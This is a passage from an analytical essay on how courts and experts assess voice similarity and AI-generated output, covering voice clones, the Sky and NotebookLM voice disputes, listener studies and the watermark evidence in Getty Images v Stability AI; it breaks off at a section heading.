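A lawyer once asked Geoffrey Morrison in court why the judge couldn't just listen to the recordings and decide. In response, Morrison and colleagues ran an experiment in 2022 that compared individual listeners with a forensic system on unfamiliar voices. The system outperformed every listener, Lab Manager reported. Criminal Legal News quoted Gary Edmond, a legal scholar on the team, as saying that identifying unfamiliar speakers is much more error-prone than judges have appreciated. Morrison uses this kind of system as an expert witness, so an independent replication would be welcome.

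In an older test, reported in *Human vs. Machine Speaker Identification with Telephone Speech*, Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal found that panels of listeners tied with the best algorithm on three-second clips from the same phone number. Both had an equal error rate of 8 percent, which is the rate of false matches and of missed matches at the cut-off where the two rates are equal. Pooling the listeners' judgments probably contributed to the tie, and it also helped the listeners who judged the forty music cases, but a judge listens alone and does not get that benefit.

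Comparing voices is less reliable when listeners rely on memory. In a 1937 experiment by Frances McGehee, 83 percent of listeners recognised a stranger's voice a day after hearing it, but only 13 percent did after five months. The share who could pick out a speaker two days later fell from 77 percent when they had heard two voices to 46 percent when they had heard five.

*Person Authentication by Voice* (Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues, 2003) lists familiarity with the speaker among the factors that make recognition by ear more reliable, and the 2022 researchers limited their conclusion to unfamiliar speakers. So the friend who recognised Yin's voice in other people's videos was a better witness than a judge hearing two clips for the first time. But even people who know a voice well can misidentify it, as Ula Hedwig's friends did when they took her for Bette Midler.

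The greater accuracy of software can also be irrelevant in imitation cases. If the complaint is that an audience took an imitator for the real singer, the audience's mistake is the harm. Software that correctly tells the two singers apart doesn't show whether anyone was misled.

### Cloned voices and the missing explanation

In 2003 Bonastre and colleagues, writing for two groups of speech scientists, warned that no scientific process could identify a person from their voice with absolute certainty. They added that automatic recognition works better when speakers cooperate, impersonators lack sophisticated technology, and nobody uses speech synthesis. Twenty years later, anyone with a web browser and a short recording of a voice could violate the last two conditions by synthesizing that voice.

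The problem arises partly because voice cloning and speaker recognition can use the same components. Voice-cloning systems need a compact description of the voice they are to copy, and speaker-recognition networks produce one. In 2018 a Google team built a system that could speak in a new person's voice from a few seconds of audio, using a network trained for speaker verification to describe the target voice. Developers also commonly use speaker-recognition scores to measure how good a clone is. They are therefore aiming for high scores, and there is no particular reason to expect a recognition system to reject their clones.

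Human listeners also do poorly. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) that participants judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time.

Voice security researchers now treat clones as a separate detection problem. The database for the fifth round of the ASVspoof research challenge, which Xin Wang and colleagues described in 2025, contains speech from about 2,000 people and attacks from 32 algorithms. One of the challenge's tasks calls for systems that both recognise the speaker and reject synthetic speech.

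In a courtroom the trouble lies in the two explanations that the likelihood ratio compares. It weighs "the suspect said this" against "some other person said this", and a clone of the suspect is neither. Suppose the other evidence makes it 50 percent likely that the suspect made the call, 40 percent that someone cloned the suspect's voice, and 10 percent that another person was speaking. Suppose also that a good clone gets a score like 0.72 as often as the real suspect does. The score is then 30 times more probable under either of the first two explanations than under the third:

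| Explanation | Before the score | Relative probability of the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect spoke | 50% | 30 | 55% |
| A clone of the suspect | 40% | 30 | 44% |
| Another person spoke | 10% | 1 | less than 1% |

The score nearly rules out another person but does not help separate the suspect from the clone, and the odds between those two remain 5 to 4. An examiner could still truthfully report the 30, but it would badly mislead a jury that had not thought of cloning. To tell the suspect from the clone, the examiner needs a second test, calibrated on real and cloned speech recorded in the conditions of the case. This test goes out of date whenever a better generator appears, because the examples used to calibrate it no longer resemble the speech being tested.

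Someone who suspects that a company copied a voice has the reverse problem, since everyone agrees that the output is synthetic and the question is whether it came from a particular person's recordings. The same arithmetic applies, but with different known pairs. An examiner would score clones against the people they were made from and against similar-sounding people unconnected to them. If the disputed voice sounds like a calm American woman of about thirty, the unconnected people should too, because almost any resemblance would look rare in a mixed group.

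The Chengdu court did not rely on any comparison of this kind for the scores offered there. Experts also offered scores in the disputes over OpenAI's Sky and Google's NotebookLM voice. Even a well-calibrated ratio would leave open the possibility that the developer hired a different actor who happens to sound like the complainant. A score can't distinguish that from copying unless the examiner also tests how high natural soundalikes score.

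## The disputes over OpenAI's Sky and Google's NotebookLM voice

OpenAI and Google have each faced a complaint that a synthetic voice copied a well-known person, and each said it had hired someone else to provide the voice. In both disputes, experts scored how similar the voices were.

### Sky and the 600 actresses

Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, had been available since September 2023, but the dispute began in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a new, more conversational assistant. That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" on X. *Her* is a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Johansson said that Altman had twice tried to license her voice, the second time two days before the demonstration, and that she had declined. She called Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice. OpenAI paused Sky and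 said it had never meant to mimic her.

At NPR's request, Arizona State University's speech lab compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, using several AI models that rate how alike two voices are. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the others, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*. About a dozen actresses were at least as close, and Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than she did.

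The lab also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's and its delivery more expressive, while her voice was slightly breathier. The models estimated the same vocal tract length (the length of the throat, mouth and nasal passages that would produce such a voice) for both. NPR did not report how many of the other actresses shared that length, so the match is hard to interpret. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

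That conclusion is fair, but the 98 percent is not the probability that OpenAI copied Johansson. An actress picked at random would rank that high about one time in 50. But people named Johansson because Sky reminded them of her or because of Altman's post, so she was likely to rank high whether or not OpenAI copied her.

Suppose the source of a cloned voice always ranks in the top dozen of the 600 actresses. Johansson's rank is then 50 times more probable if OpenAI cloned her voice than if it hired an actress whose voice had no particular likeness to hers. But if OpenAI hired an actress who sounds like Johansson, a high rank would also be expected, so the likelihood ratio between cloning and hiring a soundalike is close to 1. Hathaway's and Russell's scores count somewhat against cloning, since a clone should usually be closest to its own source. The lab could have measured how often that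 is true by cloning some of the actresses' voices and checking where each actress ranked against her own clone, but NPR mentions no such test.

DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, compared Johansson's voice with Sky's and found no match. Its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned her voice but said "only OpenAI knows" whether it used her voice, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match*. Gupta said DeepMedia trains its models on both real and synthetic voices, but he gave no error rate.

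A Washington Post investigation, summarised by IT Brew, gave better evidence of where Sky came from without comparing voices. It drew on documents, recordings, casting directors and an actress's agent, and found that OpenAI had hired an actress other than Johansson. OpenAI said it had chosen five voices from more than 400 submissions over five months, and had cast Sky before Altman first approached Johansson. By contrast, the advertising agency in Bette Midler's case asked her first and then hired someone to imitate her.

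Hiring another actress does not rule out imitation, as Ula Hedwig's job for Ford shows. Whether it is imitation depends on the instructions. Altman had left the casting to Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, who told NPR she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people compared the voices. NPR could not establish whether Altman had ever told the casting team that Johansson should be an inspiration.

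### David Greene and a score of 0.53

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, an NPR news programme with about 13 million listeners, for most of a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM, its research tool, that turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between a male and a female AI host. That autumn a former colleague emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice. Google says the male voice is based on "a paid professional actor Google hired", according to *He spent decades perfecting his voice*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

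Greene sued in a California state court in January 2026. *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) relies on an unnamed firm that scans the internet for deepfakes. The firm reported 53 to 60 percent confidence that Google had used Greene's voice to train its model, on a scale from −100 to 100 percent, and called anything above 50 percent "relatively high". The only performance figure in the complaint is a 95 percent takedown rate within 17 hours for users of the firm's automatic takedown service, which does not measure how well the firm compares voices.

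An email from the firm, attached to the complaint, shows where the percentages came from. The firm ran Greene and the AI host through four speaker-recognition models, which returned 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. These are cosine similarities. Each model reduces a recording to a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For lists of three numbers, such as (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the calculation goes like this:

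1. Multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results: 2 + 2 + 4 = 8.
2. Find each list's length by squaring its numbers, adding them and taking the square root. Both lists have a length of 3.
3. Divide the first result by the product of the lengths: 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89.

Identical lists score 1, unrelated ones score about 0 and opposite ones score −1. A score of 0.55 is therefore not a probability of 55 percent. Writing the score as a percentage is especially misleading in an American civil case, where jurors decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. A juror could easily think that 53 to 60 percent just meets that standard.

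To interpret the 0.55 score, the firm needed scores for pairs of voices whose relationship it already knew. The simplest test was to compare its recordings of Greene from two of his shows. If these scored 0.85 against each other, 0.55 would be evidence of a different speaker. If they scored 0.60, the AI host would be about as similar to Greene as his own recordings were to each other. The email doesn't include this score, scores for known clones against the people they came from, or an error rate for the 50 percent threshold.

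The firm's best step was to compare the male AI host with four other men from NPR as foils, to check whether the voice simply resembled NPR hosts in general. The closest foil, A. Martínez, scored 0.35 on one recording and 0.28 on another. Greene's higher scores are some evidence that the AI host sounds more like him than like his colleagues. But the firm listed only one score for each foil recording without naming the model that produced it, and the four models may not share a scale.

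The Sky analysis also shows that four foils are too few. If the Arizona lab had chosen only four actresses at random, it would have had about a 92 percent chance (0.98⁴) of missing all of the dozen who matched or beat Johansson. Johansson would then have ranked first, and the lab would have missed Hathaway and Russell.

The choice of foils was also poor. Greene became a candidate because listeners noticed a likeness, so the fairest foils are other men whom listeners named. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some people online thought the podcast sounded like Leo Laporte, a former technology podcaster, or like *Armchair Expert*, which Dax Shepard co-hosts. Neither man appears in the firm's email.

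The firm's chief executive then gave a "confident opinion" that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice. This was the largest leap, because the scores measure only likeness, which an actor could also have produced. The model could also have picked up a public-radio manner from many broadcasters. Greene argued that his mannerisms could not have appeared in the product unless his voice had been in the training data, but Stephen Carter reproduced Tom Waits's mannerisms by imitating him.

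Even proof that Google had trained on Greene's broadcasts would not show that the NotebookLM host's voice came from his. A general speech model can learn from thousands of speakers and then take the sound of one host from a single actor's recordings, so Greene's broadcasts could be in the training data and have contributed almost nothing to that host's voice.

Greene's side also uploaded excerpts from two episodes of his political podcast to NotebookLM and submitted the resulting audio summaries with the complaint, alongside the originals. A judge or juror who plays them will hear Greene and the AI host discuss the same subjects, which could make the voices seem more alike. A fairer test would use documents unrelated to Greene.

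### What listeners thought had happened

Some of the people who recognised Greene knew his voice well. Mike Pesca, a podcaster and former NPR colleague whose hobby is identifying voices in commercials, told the Post that he immediately thought, "That's David Greene." A commentary published by the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, described a voice that "sounded eerily like former 'Morning Edition' host David Greene". These reactions were spontaneous and came before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence than opinions sought by a lawyer. But like the reports that reached Midler, they cannot show what share of the audience recognised the voice.

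One of the complaint's own examples better fits the explanation that the AI voice has a cadence common to a whole genre of broadcasters. The complaint presents a review from the travel-technology site WIT as a comparison with Greene's voice, but the quoted passage never mentions him. The reviewer wrote that the AI podcast had the flow and cadence of "your typical NPR explainer".

The colleague who asked about a licence and Pesca, who assumed Google had paid Greene, made a different mistake from the people who heard Hedwig and thought Midler was singing. NotebookLM's hosts are openly artificial, so listeners who recognise Greene are likely to think he sold his voice, not that he is speaking. In the Waits case, the trial judge told jurors that listeners must have believed Waits himself was performing. A voice sold as synthetic could rarely meet that test, however close the imitation. Trademark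 law, which also covers mistakes about who approved a product, is a closer fit for AI voices.

### The courts separate the voice from the training data

In March 2026, Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that all four of Greene's claims were really about copying his recordings and that federal copyright law therefore displaced them (Google, 2026). It pointed to the complaint's references to "copies" and training data. Greene (2026) answered in *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Reply in Support of Motion to Remand* that those passages only described how Google had taken his voice.

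Judge Charles Breyer agreed with Greene on 23 July and sent the case back to state court. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the claims concerned what NotebookLM produces, not what Google fed into it. He reasoned that a recording can contain the whole of a particular performance but not the whole of a voice. Google objected that *Midler* had involved a human mimic, but Breyer called Greene's claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

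The order decided which court should hear the case and did not decide whether the voices are alike. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* on 29 October that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a complaint fails even if everything in it is true. The case can go ahead, and no later ruling had emerged by early December.

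Greene can win without proving that Google trained on his recordings, so he now has less need for the firm's weakest conclusion. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the Post that Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his, but not that Google trained on his recordings or even that the voices are identical. Training could still matter to one of the four claims, the one under California's publicity statute. If other judges follow Judge Noonan's reading of that statute, it would not cover an actor's imitation, and Greene would have to rely on judge-made law.

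### How often listeners accept a clone

In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs gave the researchers access to its service, and Hany Farid, one of the researchers, co-founded a company that develops detection tools. Both companies benefit if people believe that clones are convincing, though this does not make the result wrong.

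A figure like 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often listeners judge two real recordings of one person to be the same speaker, and how often they do so for recordings of two different people. Tang and Groh (2026) measured both rates in *VIPBench*, a much larger study published in November. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. These people were in groups of five who shared a gender, age bracket and broad speech community, such as Southern or New York City English. Listeners heard one recording of a public figure, then a second recording, and said whether the same person was speaking.

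| Second recording | Pairs | Listeners who said "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 100 | 91% |
| The same person on another occasion | 400 | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 400 | 59% |
| A different person from the same group | 400 | 26% |
| A clone of a different person from the group | 400 | 27% |

The clones' score of 59 percent is better than it looks, because listeners rejected nearly a third of the real pairs. Real recordings of the same person scored 43 points higher than real recordings of different people. For clones, the gap was 32 points. By that measure, the clones were about three-quarters as convincing as the real recordings.

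The difference between 59 and 80 percent may come from the software, since Tang and Groh used a service from another company, Cartesia. They also made each clone from a different recording than the one listeners compared it with, so it would have carried over some of the ways a person's voice changes from day to day.

The 26 percent is just as important for a case like Greene's. About a quarter of listeners heard two different people as one when the two shared only a gender, an age group and a speech community. If a survey found that 30 percent of people thought Greene and the AI host were the same man, most of that could be the ordinary rate at which people mistake any two men of similar background for one another.

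These results suggest that a listener is about 2.2 times (59 ÷ 27) as likely to say "same person" when a voice is a clone of that person as when it is a clone of somebody similar, so one listener's opinion is weak evidence. However, listeners did not identify the first speaker in nearly four-fifths of the trials, and people who know a voice generally do better. The opinions of Greene's old colleagues therefore probably deserve more weight than the average participant's.

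For 26 percent of the clones, most listeners thought the clone and its source were different people, and for another 16 percent they split evenly. Each clone pair had only about ten judgments, so the result for any one pair is rough. Still, a company could clone someone's voice and end up with a product that many people wouldn't recognise. Conversely, for 11 percent of the pairs from two different people, most listeners heard one speaker.

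Tang and Groh then tested how well similarity scores from eleven speech models, of the general kind that Greene's firm used, predicted the listeners' answers. The best model explained 61 percent of the variation that any model could have explained. A model's accuracy at identifying speakers was a poor guide to how well it predicted listeners' answers. One model with an error rate of 12 percent predicted them as well as models with error rates below 2 percent. So even if Greene's firm had published an excellent error rate, it would not have shown how similar the voices sound to the public. The best model agreed with the majority more often than 72 percent of individual listeners did, which suggests that a well-chosen model could be a useful check on a judge who listens alone.

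The study has some weaknesses. The ten most active listeners made 30 percent of the judgments, and two-thirds of the participants who answered a background questionnaire were women. Participants also knew they were comparing voices, whereas someone using NotebookLM hears one voice and may or may not think of Greene.

Other recent experiments test whether people can tell that a voice is synthetic. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), listeners could not do this accurately under some conditions and tended to label clones as human. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but did not make them better at spotting it. These results matter more for fraud than for Sky or NotebookLM, since nobody disputes that both voices are artificial.

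### What would settle each question

Whether the voices are alike is the easiest question to answer. A neutral expert could play listeners the AI host and recordings of real men, including Greene, Laporte, Shepard and several podcast hosts of similar age and accent, and ask how close each man sounds to the AI host. The expert could also run the recordings through a speaker model calibrated on known clones and natural soundalikes. For Sky, the comparison should include Johansson, Hathaway, Russell and the other actresses who scored highest.

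An expert needs access to the person who supplied a voice to determine where it came from. Google could identify its actor to the court in confidence, and the actor could record a new script for comparison with the AI host. If Google's account is right, the host should be much closer to the actor than to Greene. If the host is closer to Greene, Google would need to explain why. The same test with OpenAI's actress would be more informative than a comparison with 600 women with no known connection to Sky. Neither test would show whether a developer had also used recordings of Greene or Johansson as general training material, so the court would need the training records to determine that.

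The evidence of intent is mostly what people said during casting, as it was in *Waits*. The relevant documents are the casting brief, audition notes, directions to the actor, and any message that named a real person as the model for the voice. Greene has told the court that early disclosure would help show whether Google designed the voice to sound like him.

Testing for confusion requires a survey with a control. An expert could play one group a short NotebookLM conversation and another group the same script in a different synthetic male voice, then ask both whose voice, if anyone's, they think it is and whether that person gave permission. The result would depend heavily on whom the expert surveyed. Most NotebookLM users may never have listened to *Morning Edition*, in which case few could name Greene even if the voice were his. Regular listeners could, so the expert should report their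 results separately from those of other users. The expert should also exclude respondents who have heard about the lawsuit.

A researcher could check whether Sky's voice itself resembled Johansson's without running a new survey. The voice was available for about eight months before Altman's post, so the researcher could count how often users mentioned Johansson during that time. If they often did, the likeness was in the voice. If the comparisons began only in May, the post or the new assistant's more expressive delivery contributed heavily to them.

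It remains unclear whether people are recognising Greene's voice or a broadcasting style that anyone may use. Adam Eisgrau, of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told the Post that Greene might lose if a jury heard only "an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery". Two recordings would help separate the possibilities. In one, the AI host would read a plain list of words, without banter or the "uhhs" and "likes" that Greene recognised as his own. In the other, a clearly different voice would perform the usual banter, fillers included. If listeners name Greene for the word list, they are recognising his voice, but if they name him only for the banter, whoever performs it, they are recognising his style.

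## Getty Images v Stability AI and the count of imitated watermarks

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. The preview copies on its website have the Getty name in a grey banner, usually with the photographer's name underneath, and its sister site iStock marks its pictures in a similar way. Customers must pay for a licence to get a clean copy. In 2022, people using Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI, began to find the same banners on the images it generated.

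Google denies that the voice in David Greene's case came from him, but here neither side disputed where the imitated watermarks came from. Getty's expert witness, Hany Farid, who also worked on the voice-clone experiments, and Stability's, Thomas Brox, agreed that the system had trained on pictures with visible watermarks and had memorised the watermark. A network trained many times on one photograph may reproduce the whole photograph, but when the same watermark appears on many different photographs, the network may reproduce only the watermark.

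Getty sued Stability in January 2023. By the end of the trial in June 2025, it had dropped its claims that Stable Diffusion's training and output infringed copyright in Britain. It had no evidence that the training took place there, and Stability had blocked the prompts that led to the copied pictures. Getty's main remaining claims were that the software was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that the imitated watermarks infringed its trademarks. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court rejected the copyright claim because the software does not store or reproduce the photographs. To decide the trademark claim, she went through each side's tests of the software's output almost prompt by prompt.

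### At least one watermark

The two sides agreed that Getty first had to show, for each version of Stable Diffusion, that at least one user in the UK had probably received an image with a Getty watermark and that at least one had probably received an image with an iStock watermark. Getty did not have to prove that this happened often, because Stability never argued that the number of such images was too small to matter.

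Getty needed separate proof for each version because Stability had changed the training images and the filters that removed unwanted ones. Version 1 came out in August 2022 and version 2 that November. SD XL followed in 2023, as did a version numbered 1.6, which despite its name was built like SD XL. People could use the software in three ways:

- download it and run it on their own computer
- send requests from their own software to Stability's servers, through what is now called the Developer Platform
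- type prompts into a Stability website called DreamStudio

The judge held that Stability was not responsible for downloads of version 1, because a university research group had published that version on its own pages. For version 1, only images made on Stability's servers counted.

### Getty's prompts

Emma Varty, a solicitor at Getty's law firm, ran Getty's tests with Farid. Some of their prompts were Getty captions copied word for word, chosen from a list in Getty's American lawsuit against Stability's parent company. Others were captions that ChatGPT had reworded. Varty wrote the rest herself. She loosely modelled some on captions, and in others she included "news photo" or "vector art", which she thought might produce watermarks. Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its brand names.

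Getty relied on 95 images from these tests:

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | "News photo" or "vector art" | Other invented prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| SD XL and 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the 95 had an iStock watermark, one each from versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, all from "vector art" prompts. SD XL and version 1.6 produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts. But in separate tests for the abandoned copyright claim, Getty got one watermarked image from SD XL and three from version 1.6, using copied or reworded captions and one prompt that included the words "Getty Images".

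These totals leave out the attempts that produced no watermark, so they don't give a rate. Stability supplied one partial figure, for images of the singer Miley Cyrus. Getty's side had made at least 1,000 of them, and 19 had watermarks, which is at most about 2 percent even with prompts written to produce watermarks.

Varty agreed in court that she was only interested in getting watermarks. If a prompt produced ugly or ridiculous pictures but also watermarks, she would keep using it. Brox called the tests an "adversarial attack", meaning an attempt to force a system to produce a particular output, but said he did not mean this as a criticism. He accepted them as "a proof of existence". Farid agreed that the tests could not show how likely a watermark was.

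### Stability's prompts

Stability's lawyers randomly selected 1,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into version 1. They requested 4,000 images from each of versions 1.4, 2.1, SD XL and 1.6, and found no watermarks.

This was a more realistic test, but a sample of 1,000 prompts can easily miss a rare event. If one prompt in 1,000 led to a watermark, the sample would miss it 37 percent of the time. DreamStudio's users had already made more than 170 million images by October 2022, according to Stability's chief executive at the time. At the site's default of four images per prompt, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean that more than 40,000 prompts had produced a watermark. Brox said a million samples would have been better. Both experts also thought DiffusionDB leaned towards artists, who have less reason to ask for something like a news picture.

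The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were and that Stability's probably understated it. That leaves a very wide range of possible rates, and neither side ran a test that could narrow it.

Stability also tested prompts that shared words with Getty captions. Getty had searched 470,000 prompts that customers typed into its own AI image tool and found 690 that shared at least five words with a Getty caption. Stability ran 525 of these through the same four versions of Stable Diffusion, making about 2,100 images with each, and found only one possible watermark, which was badly distorted. Varty's captions had produced watermarks much more often, perhaps because she chose them from a list of pictures that Getty believed Stability had trained on. So even copying a Getty caption does not reliably produce a watermark.

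### Which prompts were realistic

Getty argued that people might paste its captions into Stable Diffusion to get a similar picture without paying. The two sides agreed to test this by examining 10,000 real prompts that users had sent to Stability's servers on three days in 2025 that Getty chose. Only one prompt shared five or more words with a caption. It was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone could write without having seen the caption.

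If these users had copied captions as often as customers of Getty's own tool, about 8 of the 10,000 prompts would have matched on ten words or more, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. Andrea Gagliano, the Getty executive who presented the search of Getty's own tool, accepted in court that the two groups behave differently. But all 10,000 prompts went to SD XL or version 1.6, and people who tried version 1 in 2022, when image generators were a novelty, may have typed different things.

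The judge rejected the copied captions because there was no evidence that any real user of Stable Diffusion had pasted one in and received a watermark. She rejected the reworded captions too, since a user would have to find a caption before rewording it. She also rejected prompts such as one that described the pop star Dua Lipa performing at Wembley Stadium on "March 20, 2022", because they followed Getty's house style for captions, including the American date format.

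The judge accepted the prompt phrases "vector art" and "news photo". In August 2022 a Reddit user had asked for "vector art" of a factory and posted the results, at least one of which had a clear iStock watermark. The following month, someone told Stability in a message on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, that prompts with this phrase "very frequently" produced such a watermark. The evidence for "news photo" was weaker. It was mainly a picture of Donald Trump in jail, made with a version of the model that was not part of the case, and Farid's evidence that users of another image generator often add stock phrases to make pictures look realistic. But Getty had to prove only one instance, and it would be surprising if no British user had typed "news photo".

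Only 17 of the 95 images came from prompts containing either phrase. Varty had written those prompts too, so the judge did not reject prompts merely because a lawyer wrote them. The judge considered whether real users wrote similar ones. This is a sensible test for any auditor, but the 17 images don't show how often users would get such results, because nobody counted how many users type "vector art".

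### Reports from real users

Getty also collected images from people who had no part in the lawsuit. One Reddit user asked for a "photo of two girls hugging", and another person asked for a Japanese temple garden and reported that half the pictures had something like a Getty stamp. Neither prompt called for a watermark. These examples are better evidence about ordinary use than Varty's captions, though people who got pictures without watermarks had no reason to post them.

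None of the users was known to be in the UK. The judge inferred, rightly it seems, that British users would have had the same experience, since nobody suggested that the software works differently in different countries.

She was much stricter about inferring one version's behaviour from another's. Getty argued that SD XL and version 1.6 must also produce watermarks because the earlier versions had. Its best example from SD XL was a comic-style picture of a musician, dated 4 March 2023. But the public could not use SD XL until 13 April, and the picture came from a chat in which Stability's staff were discussing how to remove watermarked images from the training data. In another chat that month, an employee wrote that one early model was "making a watermark every other generation" and that a later one had produced none.

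Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter and found no watermark from either version after its release. The lack of posts is weak evidence by itself, because people may stop posting about a well-known fault, but it is more convincing alongside the 2,600 failed attempts and the staff chats. The judge found that the filtering had worked well enough to prevent watermarks in ordinary use.

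She found that British users had probably received both kinds of watermark from versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, but only Getty watermarks from version 2. She found no case of either kind from SD XL or version 1.6.

### 243 million images that nobody checked

Stability held more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had made. In June 2024 its lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be "incredibly expensive". Getty's lawyers decided not to ask for them. At trial Getty suggested it would have approached disclosure differently if Stability had positively denied that users were getting watermarks. The judge rejected this, because Getty had the burden of proof and could have analysed the images or a sample of them.

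Sampling would have taken far less time than copying the whole archive. At the speed Stability's lawyers described, 100,000 randomly chosen images would have taken about 12 minutes to transfer, though selecting them might have taken longer. If one image in 10,000 had a watermark, the sample would have contained about ten watermarked images. Software could have flagged likely watermarks for people to check. With a record of which model version made each image, the parties could also have reported a separate rate for each version.

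Such a sample would have covered only DreamStudio, since Stability has no record of what people make on their own computers. But it would have replaced a long argument over what users might type with a count of what they received. The frequencies the court did see came from offhand remarks. For instance, before version 1 came out, a Stability employee noticed a watermark in about one of every 20 to 25 pictures of buildings.

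### Three kinds of average consumer

Proving that a watermark appeared was not enough, because the judge also had to decide what the "average consumer" would make of it. A court can find confusion even if many people would not be confused, as long as a significant proportion would be, and no percentage defines "significant". The judge described a different consumer for each way of using the software:

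- People who download it are technically skilled and would read the page describing it. Most would probably not click through to the licence terms.
- People who use the Developer Platform also have good technical knowledge.
- People who use DreamStudio need no special knowledge, and many would not know how the system was trained.

The judge rejected both Getty's claim that some users pay little attention to the images and Stability's claim that all users pay the closest attention. She reasoned that anybody who writes a prompt for a picture will look at the result with at least moderate care.

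Getty proposed a fourth group, people shown the image by a friend or colleague. The judge rejected this group partly because Getty had not included it in its written case and because users will usually discard a spoiled picture. The only people known to have shared watermarked images were pointing out the oddity, mostly to others who understood it. Getty had also undermined its own argument by saying that few users had complained because they discard these images.

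### What people would think the watermark meant

Stability argued that users are responsible for the results because they choose the prompts. The judge disagreed, because nobody wants a watermark and only Stability could have kept watermarked pictures out of the training data. Farid said that a Photoshop user places every pixel, but that with an image generator like Stable Diffusion, "at some point I push a button and I lose control".

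The judge found that skilled users would know that Getty had not supplied the picture, but that a significant proportion would think Getty had licensed its photographs for training. DreamStudio users might think the same, or that the picture came from Getty. Her main example was an American who got images with iStock watermarks and wrote to Getty in October 2022 to ask whether they were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. When Getty replied that there was no connection, the American answered, "I kind of assumed as much".

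The judge still read the first message as a sign of confusion, which is fair, but a single message cannot show what proportion of users would be confused. Some of the Reddit comments she quoted are evidence against confusion, since their writers knew that the watermarks came from the training data and did not assume that Getty had agreed. She acknowledged this but found that other users would still assume a licence.

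In her account of the trademark evidence, the judge mentions no consumer survey from either side. English judges may rely on their own common sense when the goods are ordinary, but an image generator was not an ordinary product in 2022, so a survey could have helped. Researchers could have shown some people the temple garden with its watermark and others, as a control, the same picture with a banner of meaningless letters. But the legal question is how consumers saw the watermark when Stability released each version, and people surveyed for the 2025 trial would have had years to learn how these systems work.

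### Four images

Trademark disputes usually concern one logo that looks the same every time. Stable Diffusion draws the watermark anew each time, so the result can be nearly perfect or an unreadable smudge. The court therefore told Getty before the trial to choose four images to compare with its trademarks, two from its own tests and two from real users, and Stability declined to help choose them.

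The first of the four images Getty chose was a picture of Barack Obama that version 2.1 had made from a copied caption. The watermark matched Getty's except for a stray apostrophe, which the judge thought people would not notice. She excluded the image because no realistic prompt had produced such a clear copy.

The temple garden image, also from version 2.1, came from a real user. Its watermark read something like "imaiges". The judge found the extra letter too noticeable for the watermark to be identical, but thought the watermark similar enough to confuse people. She stressed that this result applied to that image. Users would be more likely to realise that Getty had no connection to an image with a more distorted watermark or obvious faults.

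The other two images had iStock watermarks that she found identical to the trademark. One showed spaceships and came from Varty's prompt "Vector art spaceship", entered into version 1.2. The other came from a real user, but nobody knew which version had made it.

After seeing the judgment in draft, Getty asked the judge to consider 17 more images from its tests. She refused, because Getty could have argued about them at the trial. The refusal affected the result because, although she had found that British users of version 1 had probably received Getty watermarks, Getty had not argued its case on any suitable example, so she made no finding of infringement for those watermarks.

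| Version | Watermark | Probably reached a UK user | Infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on Stability's servers | iStock | Yes | Yes, identical and also confusing |
| 1, on Stability's servers | Getty | Yes | None found |
| 2 | iStock | No | No |
| 2 | Getty | Yes | Yes, confusing but not identical |
| SD XL and 1.6 | Either | No | No |

The finding for version 2 is based on one image. The judge wrote that the number of similar watermarks British users had received was "unknowable" on the evidence she had.

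### Harm to Getty's reputation

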